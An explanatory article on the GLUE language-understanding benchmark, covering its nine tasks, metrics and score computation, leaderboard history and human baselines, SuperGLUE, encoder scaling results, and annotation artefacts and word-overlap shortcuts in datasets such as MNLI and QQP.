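# Limitations of the GLUE benchmark and why researchers still report it

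## The nine GLUE tasks and how the score is computed

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine English-language tasks that researchers use to test how well a computer model handles sentences. In each task, the model judges one sentence or a pair of them, for instance whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions ask the same thing. A team from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE in 2018, together with a website that scored and ranked submissions. A model's GLUE score is the plain average of its task scores, with a maximum of 100. Researchers still report this score. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026), for example, gives a GLUE score of 91.0 in its abstract.

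### Encoders, pretraining and fine-tuning

Researchers still report GLUE mostly for encoders. An encoder reads a whole text in both directions and turns it into vectors, lists of numbers that another program can use to classify or search for the text. The best-known encoder is Google's BERT. Its vector for each word draws on the words on both sides, whereas OpenAI's GPT reads from left to right, so GPT's vector for a word can reflect only that word and the ones before it (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

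Building such a model takes two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns from unlabelled text, in BERT's case about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In masked language modelling, the training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random and hides most of them, and the model has to predict the originals from the surrounding text. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. After pretraining, the model cannot yet do any of the GLUE tasks.

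Fine-tuning is the second stage: further training on the labelled examples of one task. For GLUE, Devlin and colleagues put a special marker in front of every text and used the vector C that BERT computes for this marker as a summary of the whole. They then added one new layer, a grid of weights W with a row for each possible label, and computed the probability of each label as

softmax(CWᵀ)

where softmax is a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers summing to 1. Training adjusts W and all of the encoder's own parameters together. The new part is tiny. In the smaller version of BERT, C has 768 entries, so a task with two labels adds 1,536 weights to a model that already has 110 million. Fine-tuning is also cheap. Devlin and colleagues put the cost of replicating all their results, given the pretrained model, at no more than an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors.

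### What the designers wanted

*GLUE Explained* (McCormick and Ryan, 2019) describes how researchers used to design a model for a single task, sometimes a single dataset, and judge it on that task. A pretrained model is meant to be a shared core for many tasks, so results on any one task don't show whether one pretraining method is better than another.

An earlier benchmark, SentEval, was a suite of sentence classification tasks that accepted only models that turn each sentence into a vector in isolation. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) objected that the best systems for tasks such as question answering compare two sentences word by word, which SentEval's format rules out. They also found many of its tasks too close to sentiment analysis, and others so nearly solved that scores on them were not very informative. GLUE therefore accepts any model that can process single sentences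 and sentence pairs and return predictions.

Wang and colleagues based all nine tasks on existing datasets. They chose these because the field had "implicitly agreed" they were challenging and interesting, and made sure they varied in genre, size and difficulty. They included tasks with very little training data to reward models that carry knowledge from one task to another. A model that learns such a task from scratch has too few examples, so they expected that training a separate model for each task without any pretraining would "ultimately" become uncompetitive.

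Their own first results partly supported this. Their best model trained jointly on all the tasks averaged 70.0, compared with 66.5 for the best set of models trained on one task each. Devlin and colleagues then reached the same goal by fine-tuning a separate copy of BERT for each task, so the copies shared only their pretrained starting point. The larger BERT gained most over the smaller one on the tasks with the least training data, which is roughly where transferred knowledge should make a difference. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), GLUE had by then become a general marker of progress in language processing research.

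### The nine tasks

The sizes below come from the GLUE dataset card published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. The development set holds labelled examples for choosing settings, and the test set is for the final score.

| Task | Source of the text | Training | Development | Test | What the model must decide | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Books and articles on linguistic theory | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 | Is the sentence acceptable English? | Matthews correlation |
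| SST-2 | Film reviews | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Online news | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | Do two sentences mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | Headlines, captions, inference data | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | Questions from the website Quora | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 | Do two questions mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 |
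| MNLI | Ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports | 392,702 | 19,647 | 19,643 | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages with questions | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | Accuracy |
| RTE | News and Wikipedia | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | Accuracy |
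| WNLI | Fiction books | 635 | 71 | 146 | Does the sentence still follow once a noun replaces the pronoun? | Accuracy |

The GLUE paper lists 7,000 training examples for STS-B, which is roughly the size of its training and development sets combined. MNLI has the largest training set, more than 600 times the size of WNLI's.

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, as linguists use the term. In an invented example, "The children are likely to leave" is acceptable but "The children are probable to leave" is not, although both are understandable. SST-2, the other single-sentence task, tests only sentiment classification.

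In QQP (Quora Question Pairs), the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and their wording may be misleading. "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way for a grown-up to take up swimming?" would count as the same question (the examples are again invented). "How can an adult teach swimming?" shares more words with the first but has a different meaning. MRPC poses the same problem with pairs of sentences extracted automatically from news sites. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are instead of answering yes or no. It is the only GLUE task in which the model predicts a number.

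The remaining four tasks are forms of natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. MNLI has three possible answers. Suppose the premise is "The committee met on Tuesday and approved the budget." The hypothesis "The committee approved the budget" is an entailment, "The committee rejected the budget" is a contradiction, and "The meeting lasted three hours" is neutral, because the premise neither implies it nor rules it out. MNLI's development and test sets each have a matched part, drawn from the same kinds of text as the training data, and a mismatched part, drawn from other kinds.

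Wang and colleagues had to rework some material to fit this format:

- **QNLI** began as a question-answering dataset in which a system had to find the answer within a Wikipedia paragraph. The team paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph and discarded pairs with few words in common. The model now says whether the sentence holds the answer and no longer has to locate it.
- **RTE** pools the data of four annual competitions in recognising entailment. Some of these used three labels, so the team merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment".
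- **WNLI** derives from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns. From an invented sentence such as "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped", the conversion produces the hypotheses "Maria had helped" and "Anna had helped", and the model judges each one separately. Encoder papers usually leave WNLI out because of faults in its construction.

GLUE also comes with a diagnostic set of about 1,100 handmade inference examples that test specific difficulties such as double negation. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second does not entail the first. Results on this set do not count toward the GLUE score.

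### The metrics

Accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation all start from the same four counts. Call one of a task's two labels positive and the other negative. TP (true positives) is the number of positive examples that the model labels positive, and TN (true negatives) the number of negative examples that it labels negative. FP (false positives) counts the negatives that it takes for positives, and FN (false negatives) the positives that it misses. Then:

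accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Accuracy is the share of right answers, including on MNLI, which has three labels. F1 ignores true negatives, so it measures how well the model identifies the positive class. Matthews correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0.

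The choice of metric matters when one label is much more common than the other. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases. On 100 pairs, a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have 68 true positives and 32 false positives. Its accuracy would be 0.68 and its F1 would be 136/168, or 0.81. Its Matthews correlation would be 0 by convention, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. CoLA's labels are also unbalanced, and Wang and colleagues followed the dataset's creators in scoring it with Matthews correlation. The effect is visible in their first results, where two older methods of representing sentences scored 0.0 on CoLA but reached accuracies of 80.0 and 81.8 on SST-2.

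STS-B needs a different kind of measure because its answers are numbers. Pearson correlation measures how closely the model's similarity ratings and the human ratings fit a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their rank orders. GLUE reports every metric multiplied by 100, so a Matthews correlation of 0.651 appears as 65.1, alongside accuracies given as percentages.

### From task scores to one number

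The GLUE score is a macro-average, meaning that every task counts equally however many examples it has. If s₁ to s_T are the scores on T tasks, then

GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

Where a task has two metrics, their mean serves as the task's score. The best of the designers' own models shows how this works on the official nine tasks. It scored 33.6 on CoLA, 90.4 on SST-2, 79.8 on QNLI, 58.9 on RTE and 65.1 on WNLI. On MRPC it had an accuracy of 78.0 and an F1 of 84.4, which makes 81.2. The same step gives 73.7 for QQP, 73.25 for STS-B and, from the two parts of its test set, 74.3 for MNLI. The nine numbers add up to 630.25, and a ninth of that is 70.0. (The 65.1 on WNLI is what a program gets by always giving the more common answer. None of the team's models did better.)

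Current encoder papers compute the score a little differently, and ModernBERT is one example. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced this encoder in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. Its base version has 149 million parameters, and they pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fine-tuned it on MNLI, the large inference task, before fine-tuning it on RTE's 2,490 training pairs. They also started from the MNLI-tuned model for MRPC and STS-B.

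Warner and colleagues then ran a hyperparameter sweep, repeating the fine-tuning with different settings to find the best. For RTE they tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the model), four values of weight decay (which keeps the weights small) and one, two or three passes through the data, or 48 combinations in all. The settings they kept for the base model include three passes. With these settings, the model scored 87.4 on the 277 pairs in the development set, which corresponds to 242 right answers.

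Seven other tasks went through much the same procedure. The published scores of ModernBERT-base, which Park and colleagues reprint in full, are, from highest to lowest:

| SST-2 | QNLI | MRPC | QQP | STS-B | MNLI | RTE | CoLA | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.0 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 89.1 | 87.4 | 65.1 | 707.6 |

Dividing by eight gives 88.45. The paper reports 88.4, presumably calculated from unrounded task scores. RTE, with 277 development pairs, counts as much toward the average as QQP, with 40,430.

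### Test scores and development scores

The designers meant the official score to come from the test sets, which they released without labels. In one forum thread, *Sst2 dataset labels look worng*, a user asks why every test label in the public copy of SST-2 reads −1, and learns that the true labels are secret. To get a score, researchers run their model on the test sentences and upload its predictions to the GLUE website, which grades them and places the model on a public leaderboard. The site limits each user to two submissions a day, which makes it harder for a team to try many variants and keep whichever happens to match the hidden labels. Withholding the labels protects some tasks better than others, because only four of the nine test sets (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) use labels that had never been public in any form.

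Most encoder papers now report the development score, which researchers can compute without submitting to a server because the labels are public. The usual protocol, as Park and colleagues describe it, leaves out WNLI and uses one metric per task: Matthews correlation for CoLA, Pearson correlation for STS-B, and accuracy for the rest, with MNLI scored only on its matched set. Researchers also use the same development sets to choose the settings.

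The official test score and the development score are both called the GLUE score, but they can differ by several points. BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models, scored 80.5 on the official leaderboard in 2018. Devlin and colleagues reported 82.1 in their results table, also from test data scored by the server. Their average excludes WNLI and counts the two parts of MNLI separately; weighting the eight remaining tasks equally would give 81.55. Warner and colleagues list the same model at 85.2, which is a development score from a later team's fine-tuning.

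QQP accounts for a good part of the difference. BERT-large scores 72.1 on QQP in the 2018 table, which lists F1 on the test set, and 90.9 in the later table. Wang and colleagues had noticed that QQP's test set has a different mix of labels from its training set, and F1 is sensitive to that mix. Their best model had nearly the same accuracy on the development set (84.6) and the test set (84.3), but its F1 fell from 79.6 to 63.1.

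## When models passed the human baseline, and how much room is left

A model overtook people on GLUE a little over a year after the benchmark's release. The best system at launch in 2018 averaged 70.0 on the nine official test sets. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated human performance on the same tasks at 87.1, and on 6 June 2019 a Microsoft model passed that figure with 87.6. Since then, the largest models have scored close to the highest the data allow, but small encoders still have several points to gain.

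### The leaderboard from 2018 to 2022

These are official test scores, averaged over all nine tasks.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Best of the GLUE designers' own models | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| 2018 | BERT-large | 80.5 |
| February 2019 | MT-DNN | 82.7 |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN, later version | 83.9 |
| June 2019 | MT-DNN, later version | 87.6 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
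| January 2022 | Vega v1 | 91.3 |

MT-DNN is BERT with a different method of fine-tuning. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) trained a single copy of BERT on many tasks together, so that a small task such as RTE could benefit from the data of a large one such as MNLI. Nangia and Bowman call the May version of the model BigBird.

Most of the 3.7-point jump between late May and early June probably came from one task, WNLI. Until that spring, no system had scored above 65.1 on WNLI, the result of always giving the more common answer. Then several teams found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best score rose to 90.4, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues report in *SuperGLUE* (2019). A gain of 25.3 points on one task in nine adds 2.8 points to the average. Without WNLI, which encoder papers now leave out, models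 passed the human baseline earlier. In Nangia and Bowman's table, BigBird averages 86.2 on the other eight tasks and people average 85.9, so the two were already about level in May.

Progress then slowed. *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, a results page for a later version of MT-DNN, lists that version at 89.9 and Google's T5 at 89.7. By January 2022, two and a half years after models passed the human baseline, the top score had risen another 3.7 points.

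That top score belonged to Vega v1, an encoder with 1.3 billion parameters. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe the model in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation*. The first phase of pretraining took about 20 days on 320 graphics processors. They also adapted the model to the test sets. For WNLI, they had the model label the test sentences, added its predictions to the training data, fine-tuned it again and repeated the cycle. For CoLA, they used a related method that also drew on outside data. Neither method uses the hidden labels, but both fit the model to the specific test sentences, so part of the 91.3 reflects work aimed at the leaderboard.

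Eight other systems in Zhong and colleagues' table scored between 90.3 and 91.2. Researchers call this saturation, meaning the best scores are so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer distinguishes strong models from one another.

It is unclear whether the GLUE server still grades new submissions. According to CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on an independent tracking site, the leaderboard has received very few since 2022, but it could still be open.

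### What the human estimate measures

Nangia and Bowman hired workers on a crowdsourcing platform. For each task, workers read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples from the development set, where they could click a button to see the correct answers. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not go on to the main task, but this was a weak filter because the platform could not stop people from changing their answers after looking. The researchers then drew 500 random examples from each test set, or 145 for WNLI, and had five workers label each one. They used the majority label as the human answer, except for STS-B, where they averaged the five ratings. GLUE's organisers scored the results against the hidden labels.

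The human baseline of 87.1 is the score of a vote among five beginner crowdworkers. Voting probably raised it above what one typical worker would achieve. Nangia and Bowman still called the estimate conservative, because people with more training could do better. On CoLA, for example, five linguistics doctoral students had earlier scored 71.3 by vote on 200 sentences, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers.

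QQP was a harder case because Nangia and Bowman had no access to the instructions behind its labels and could not write short ones that matched them. The models could learn the labelling conventions from 364,000 labelled pairs, and this advantage is visible in the task scores.

| Task | People | BigBird, May 2019 | Vega v1, January 2022 | Vega v1 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 65.4 | 73.8 | +7.4 |
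| SST-2 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 97.9 | +0.1 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 89.65 | 93.55 | +10.0 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 89.25 | 93.3 | +0.65 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 81.15 | 83.9 | +13.95 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 87.65 | 92.0 | −0.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.8 | 96.7 | +5.5 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 85.1 | 92.4 | −1.2 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.9 | +2.0 |
| Average | 87.1 | 83.9 | 91.3 | +4.2 |

In May 2019 people led on six tasks and trailed on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. The QNLI comparison is loose, because the organisers had replaced that test set after the workers labelled it. By January 2022 people led Vega v1 only on RTE and the mismatched part of MNLI. Another system in Zhong and colleagues' table, TuringNLR v5, had passed people on RTE with 94.1, so people still led every system only on mismatched MNLI, where they scored 92.8 and the best system 92.4. Such small differences mean little, because one answer in a sample of 500 is worth 0.2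 points. The table also shows a DeBERTa-based system above the human score on WNLI, at 96.6, although Zhong and colleagues describe Vega v1 as the first model to beat people on that task.

Vega v1's nine task scores exceed the human scores by 38 points in total, and 24 of those points come from MRPC and QQP, the two tasks that test whether a pair of sentences means the same thing. The date when models passed the human baseline also depends heavily on these two tasks. If the crowdworkers had matched BERT-large on both, the human average would have been 88.7, and neither MT-DNN in June 2019 nor XLNet in July would have passed it.

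Nangia and Bowman checked whether unclear instructions had lowered human scores. They kept only the test examples on which all five workers agreed, reasoning that this would remove cases the instructions did not settle. The human average rose to 93.7 and BERT-large's to 83.5, widening the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. Selecting examples on which people agree favours people, but the results by task are still consistent with unclear instructions having lowered their scores. On MRPC, people moved from several points behind BERT to about one point ahead, and on QQP, BERT's lead in accuracy shrank from roughly 9 points to 3.

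Models also had the advantage of more training data than the workers, who had practised on 20 examples per task. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT-large on at most 500 examples per task, its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

Scoring "above human" on GLUE therefore means only that a model trained on a dataset's own examples, often tens or hundreds of thousands of them, reproduces its labels more often than the majority vote of five briefly instructed workers does. Bowman adds, in slides for a 2020 talk titled *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, that some examples are matters of opinion, and that a model is probably better than a person at predicting which answer most people would give. Ambiguous examples may therefore make models look better at the task than they are.

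### SuperGLUE

Much of the team behind GLUE was already preparing a successor when Nangia and Bowman published their estimate of human performance. By July 2019 the best model outscored people on four tasks and on average, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues judged GLUE "no longer a suitable metric" for quantifying progress. They did not think models had matched human understanding, because on GLUE's handmade diagnostic examples models reached only 0.42 on a three-label version of Matthews correlation, compared with 0.80 for people. On some kinds of sentence, models did no better than chance.

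For the new benchmark, SuperGLUE, the team issued a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They discarded those with unsuitable licences or formats, then ran a BERT-based model and a human baseline on the rest. They dropped any task that was too hard for people without long training or too easy for BERT, which left eight tasks.

| Task | Training examples | What the model must do |
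|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9,427 | Answer a yes/no question about a passage |
| CB | 250 | Decide whether a text commits its speaker to a claim, its opposite or neither |
| COPA | 400 | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event from two options |
| MultiRC | 5,100 | Mark every correct answer to a question about a paragraph |
| ReCoRD | 101,000 | Restore a name missing from a statement about a news article |
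| RTE | 2,500 | Decide whether one text entails another, as in GLUE |
| WiC | 6,000 | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts |
| WSC | 554 | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun |

SuperGLUE keeps the two GLUE tasks that its team considered hardest, RTE and WNLI, but replaces WNLI with WSC, which uses the same kind of pronoun puzzle and asks directly what the pronoun refers to. Several of the other tasks involve whole paragraphs, which GLUE's format excludes. All but one of the tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples, which reduces the advantage that models gained from large datasets such as QQP. The team also measured human performance on every task before release, so researchers could see from the start how far models were from the human baseline.

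When SuperGLUE appeared in 2019, the best model trailed people by nearly 20 points, but two models had passed them by early January 2021, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* (2021) identifies the first to do so as a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters. According to CodeSOTA, the top score levelled off at about 91.3 in 2022, compared with a human baseline of 89.8.

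Even before models passed that baseline, Bowman doubted that anyone could soon build another benchmark of the same type, and asked whether models were improving faster than researchers' ability to write hard tests. One option in the slides is a dataset on which people score above 99%, with at least 100,000 test examples, so that researchers could distinguish even near-perfect models. Bowman considered this feasible but slow, expensive and risky. Meanwhile, encoder papers mostly continued to use GLUE.

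### Scores by model size

The top models on the GLUE leaderboard, whose scores the benchmark no longer separates, were large and used elaborate fine-tuning. Many encoders in use are far smaller, and GLUE may still show differences between them.

The clearest evidence comes from Ettin, a family of models that Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained from the same data sources with nearly the same method at every size. On GLUE, its encoders score as follows:

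| Parameters | 17M | 32M | 68M | 150M | 400M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE score | 79.2 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| Gain over the previous size | – | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

From 17 to 68 million parameters, each rough doubling in size adds about four points. Going from 400 million to 1 billion adds 0.8, and almost half of that comes from CoLA. The two largest models both score 93.0 on QQP.

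The last step may understate the gain from size, because Weller and colleagues ran short of computing power and trained the 1B model on about 667 billion tokens, a third of what the others received. Park and colleagues gave their larger encoders more training. With 15% of words masked, their models scored 88.9 at 150 million parameters, 90.2 at 380 million and 91.8 at 1.3 billion. Their last step added roughly 0.9 points per doubling in size, compared with 0.6 for Ettin. Larger encoders still gain from added size, but much more slowly than the smallest ones.

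Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, cite the Ettin pattern as a reason to work on small models, where a better training method should have the largest effect. They pretrained EdgeCoder, an encoder with 31 million parameters, mainly by replaced-token detection, in which the model decides for every word whether another program has swapped it. It scored 86.0, 2.5 points above the Ettin model of about the same size. Some of this may reflect CoLA alone, since Park and colleagues found that a short period of replaced-token detection raised their model's CoLA score far more than its other scores. Even so, a gap of this size would be hard to find among recent encoders near 400 million parameters:

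| Model | Year | About 30M | About 150M | 200M to 400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 2024 | – | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | – | – | 89.0 |
| Ettin | 2025 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| LFM2.5-Encoder | 2026 | – | – | 88.2 and 89.2 |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | – | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| EdgeCoder | 2026 | 86.0 | – | – |

The lower scores in the last column belong mostly to smaller models. NeoBERT has 222 million parameters, and the two LFM2.5 encoders have 230 and 355 million. Between 2024 and 2026, the best score rose by only 0.6 points among the three models with 380 to 395 million parameters, and by 1.1 points among models with about 150 million.

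All the scores in this part are development scores on eight tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the human score of 87.1, which is a test score on nine. Comparing them would make Ettin's 68M model, at 87.2, seem to match people. Part of the difference comes from how the averages are calculated. Dropping WNLI from Nangia and Bowman's test results and using one metric per task, as encoder papers do, lowers the human score only to 86.9. It raises BERT-large's score to 83.4, still below its 85.2 on the development sets. A fair comparison would need human labels for the development sets, collected and scored under the same rules.

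### Whether the ceiling lies in GLUE or in the encoders

If scores stop rising, the benchmark may have run out of headroom or the models may have stopped improving. In October 2026, Park and colleagues, who developed UltraBERT, produced the most direct evidence on this. They trained encoders of 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens, more than four times ModernBERT's total, and fine-tuned copies from several points during training. GLUE scores stopped rising after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, but the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, kept falling.

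Scores on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, flattened even earlier than GLUE scores, with no significant improvement after the first measurement, at 275 billion tokens. BEIR has plenty of headroom, since the best encoder in Park and colleagues' comparison scores 47.7 out of 100. The GLUE plateau alone would be consistent with models still learning in ways GLUE could not measure, but a ceiling in GLUE cannot explain why search scores stopped improving too.

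Park and colleagues then compared their 1.3B encoder with SmolLM2, a 1.7B decoder (a model that reads from left to right and generates text), on six multiple-choice question-answering benchmarks. Given only five worked examples, both models improved as pretraining went on. After further training on the multiple-choice format, the encoder's accuracy levelled off while the decoder's kept rising. Park and colleagues concluded that encoders have an upper limit that more pretraining tokens cannot raise.

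This comparison doesn't show whether the decoder would also have kept improving on GLUE, because the test covered question answering and the two models differ in size and training data as well as type. Results from Weller and colleagues suggest that switching to a decoder is not an easy way to raise a GLUE score. They trained encoders and decoders of the same size on the same data, and at 1 billion parameters the encoder scored 91.8 on GLUE's MNLI task and the decoder scored 89.9.

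The bound also depends on the training method. Park and colleagues raised the GLUE score of their 150M encoder from 87.5 to 89.5 by hiding 6% of the words during pretraining instead of 50%. Both versions were trained on enough tokens for scores to level off. They also gained 0.6 points with a 380M encoder by training it to imitate the 1.3B one. At these sizes, better training methods still raise GLUE scores, so a plateau in scores as tokens increase reflects how researchers train encoders more than it reflects the benchmark.

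A ceiling in GLUE is the more likely explanation for the similar scores of the largest models. T5 has 11 billion parameters and averaged 89.7, while a version of MT-DNN with 356 million, about a thirtieth as many, averaged 89.9. The two also differ in design and fine-tuning. By 2022, systems from several competing teams scored within a point of one another. Wrong labels in the datasets keep the highest attainable score below 100, so a model scoring 91 has less than nine points left to gain.

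## Annotation artefacts and construction faults in the datasets

A GLUE score is evidence of language understanding only if a model has to do the tasks to get that score. On some GLUE datasets, a model can get part of its score by using annotation artefacts. These are patterns, left by the way people wrote or labelled the data, that let a model guess the label without doing the task. The best-documented artefacts are in MNLI, and QQP has a similar weakness. WNLI, QNLI and QQP also have faults that arose when researchers converted or divided the data. These problems can exist even when every label is correct.

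### How a hypothesis gives away its label

Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses to order. Each worker saw a premise and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that workers fell back on a few habits that let them do this quickly. For the invented premise "A girl is playing the violin in the park", a worker in a hurry might write these:

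| Label | Quick method | Hypothesis | Words typical of the label in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Make the premise vaguer | Someone is playing an instrument. | some, something, various |
| Neutral | Add a plausible detail or reason | The girl is practising because she has a concert. | because, popular, many |
| Contradiction | Negate the premise | Nobody is playing music. | no, never, nothing |

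To find the typical words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This measure is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. No single word reveals the label of many examples. Of the five words most typical of contradiction in MNLI, the most common appears in only 7.6% of contradictions, and "because" appears in 4.1% of neutral hypotheses. The artefacts have a larger combined effect because workers had many such habits.

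The instructions given to workers may have encouraged some of these artefacts. SNLI, an older dataset collected in the same way, used image captions as premises. Its guidelines included a premise about two dogs running through a field, with a sample entailment about animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" turned out to be among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. Some phrases in such data appear with only one label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" has the label "contradiction", and attributes this to negation being the easiest way to contradict a sentence.

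Researchers can test how well these patterns predict the labels by training a classifier on the hypotheses and labels alone, without the premises. Since the task is to judge how two sentences relate, such a classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label. Two teams ran this test on MNLI in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, which uses only words and short word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that reads the words in order.

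| Accuracy on MNLI | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label (Gururangan and colleagues) | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Hypothesis only (Gururangan and colleagues) | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Always the commonest label (Poliak and colleagues) | 35.45 | 35.22 |
| Hypothesis only (Poliak and colleagues) | 55.52 | 55.18 |

Both classifiers got more than half the examples right, but guessing would get about a third right. A classifier would score 54% or 55% if it recognised the label of about 30% of the hypotheses and gave the most common label to the rest. That 30% is a rough measure of how much of MNLI a model can answer from the hypothesis alone.

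Poliak and colleagues tested a model that was given only the hypothesis on ten inference datasets, of which only MNLI is in GLUE. On six of them, the model did better than always guessing the most common label. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write the hypotheses. It also gained 21 points on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically, so asking people to write hypotheses is not the only source of artefacts. It gained nothing on another dataset, which was converted by replacing pronouns in the same way as WNLI.

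Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much models that see both sentences benefit from the artefacts. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier had got it right and "hard" if it hadn't. The best of three models, DIIN, scored 87.6 on the easy part of the matched set and 64.1 on the hard part, for 77.0 overall. About 47 of those 77 points came from easy examples. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero on the hard part, where those clues fail, so DIIN's 64.1 shows that it also used the premise.

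Artefacts are difficult to remove once the data exist. Deleting every contradiction containing "no", for example, would make the word a clue for entailment or neutral instead. Some researchers change the training rather than the data. One approach is to train a deliberately weak model on the clues alone, then train the main model with less weight on the examples the weak one answers confidently. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does this with a hypothesis-only version of ELECTRA, an encoder. Other researchers check new datasets with hypothesis-only models before relying on them. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that such models scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. MNLI was created before this check became common, and GLUE still uses its examples.

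### Word overlap in MNLI and QQP

Some shortcuts use both sentences. In MNLI, a hypothesis that consists entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. A model can therefore do well by answering "entailment" whenever the words match, whatever their order. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect three versions of this shortcut:

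- Lexical overlap: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words.
- Subsequence: assume that it entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent: assume that it entails any complete phrase or clause within it.

Each version of the shortcut is a special case of the one before. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The shortcut gives the right answer for pairs from half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and tested it on HANS without further training. HANS has two labels, so guessing would score 50%. The examples below are invented but follow HANS's patterns.

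| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The nurse near the pilot laughed. | The pilot laughed. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the nurse sang, the pilot left. | The nurse sang. | 98% | 16% |

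BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, as in the first row. A model would get scores this low by following the shortcut almost every time, whereas random guessing would give scores nearer 50%.

The sentences in HANS are somewhat unnatural, so McCoy and colleagues tested whether people could label them correctly. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were not following the shortcut.

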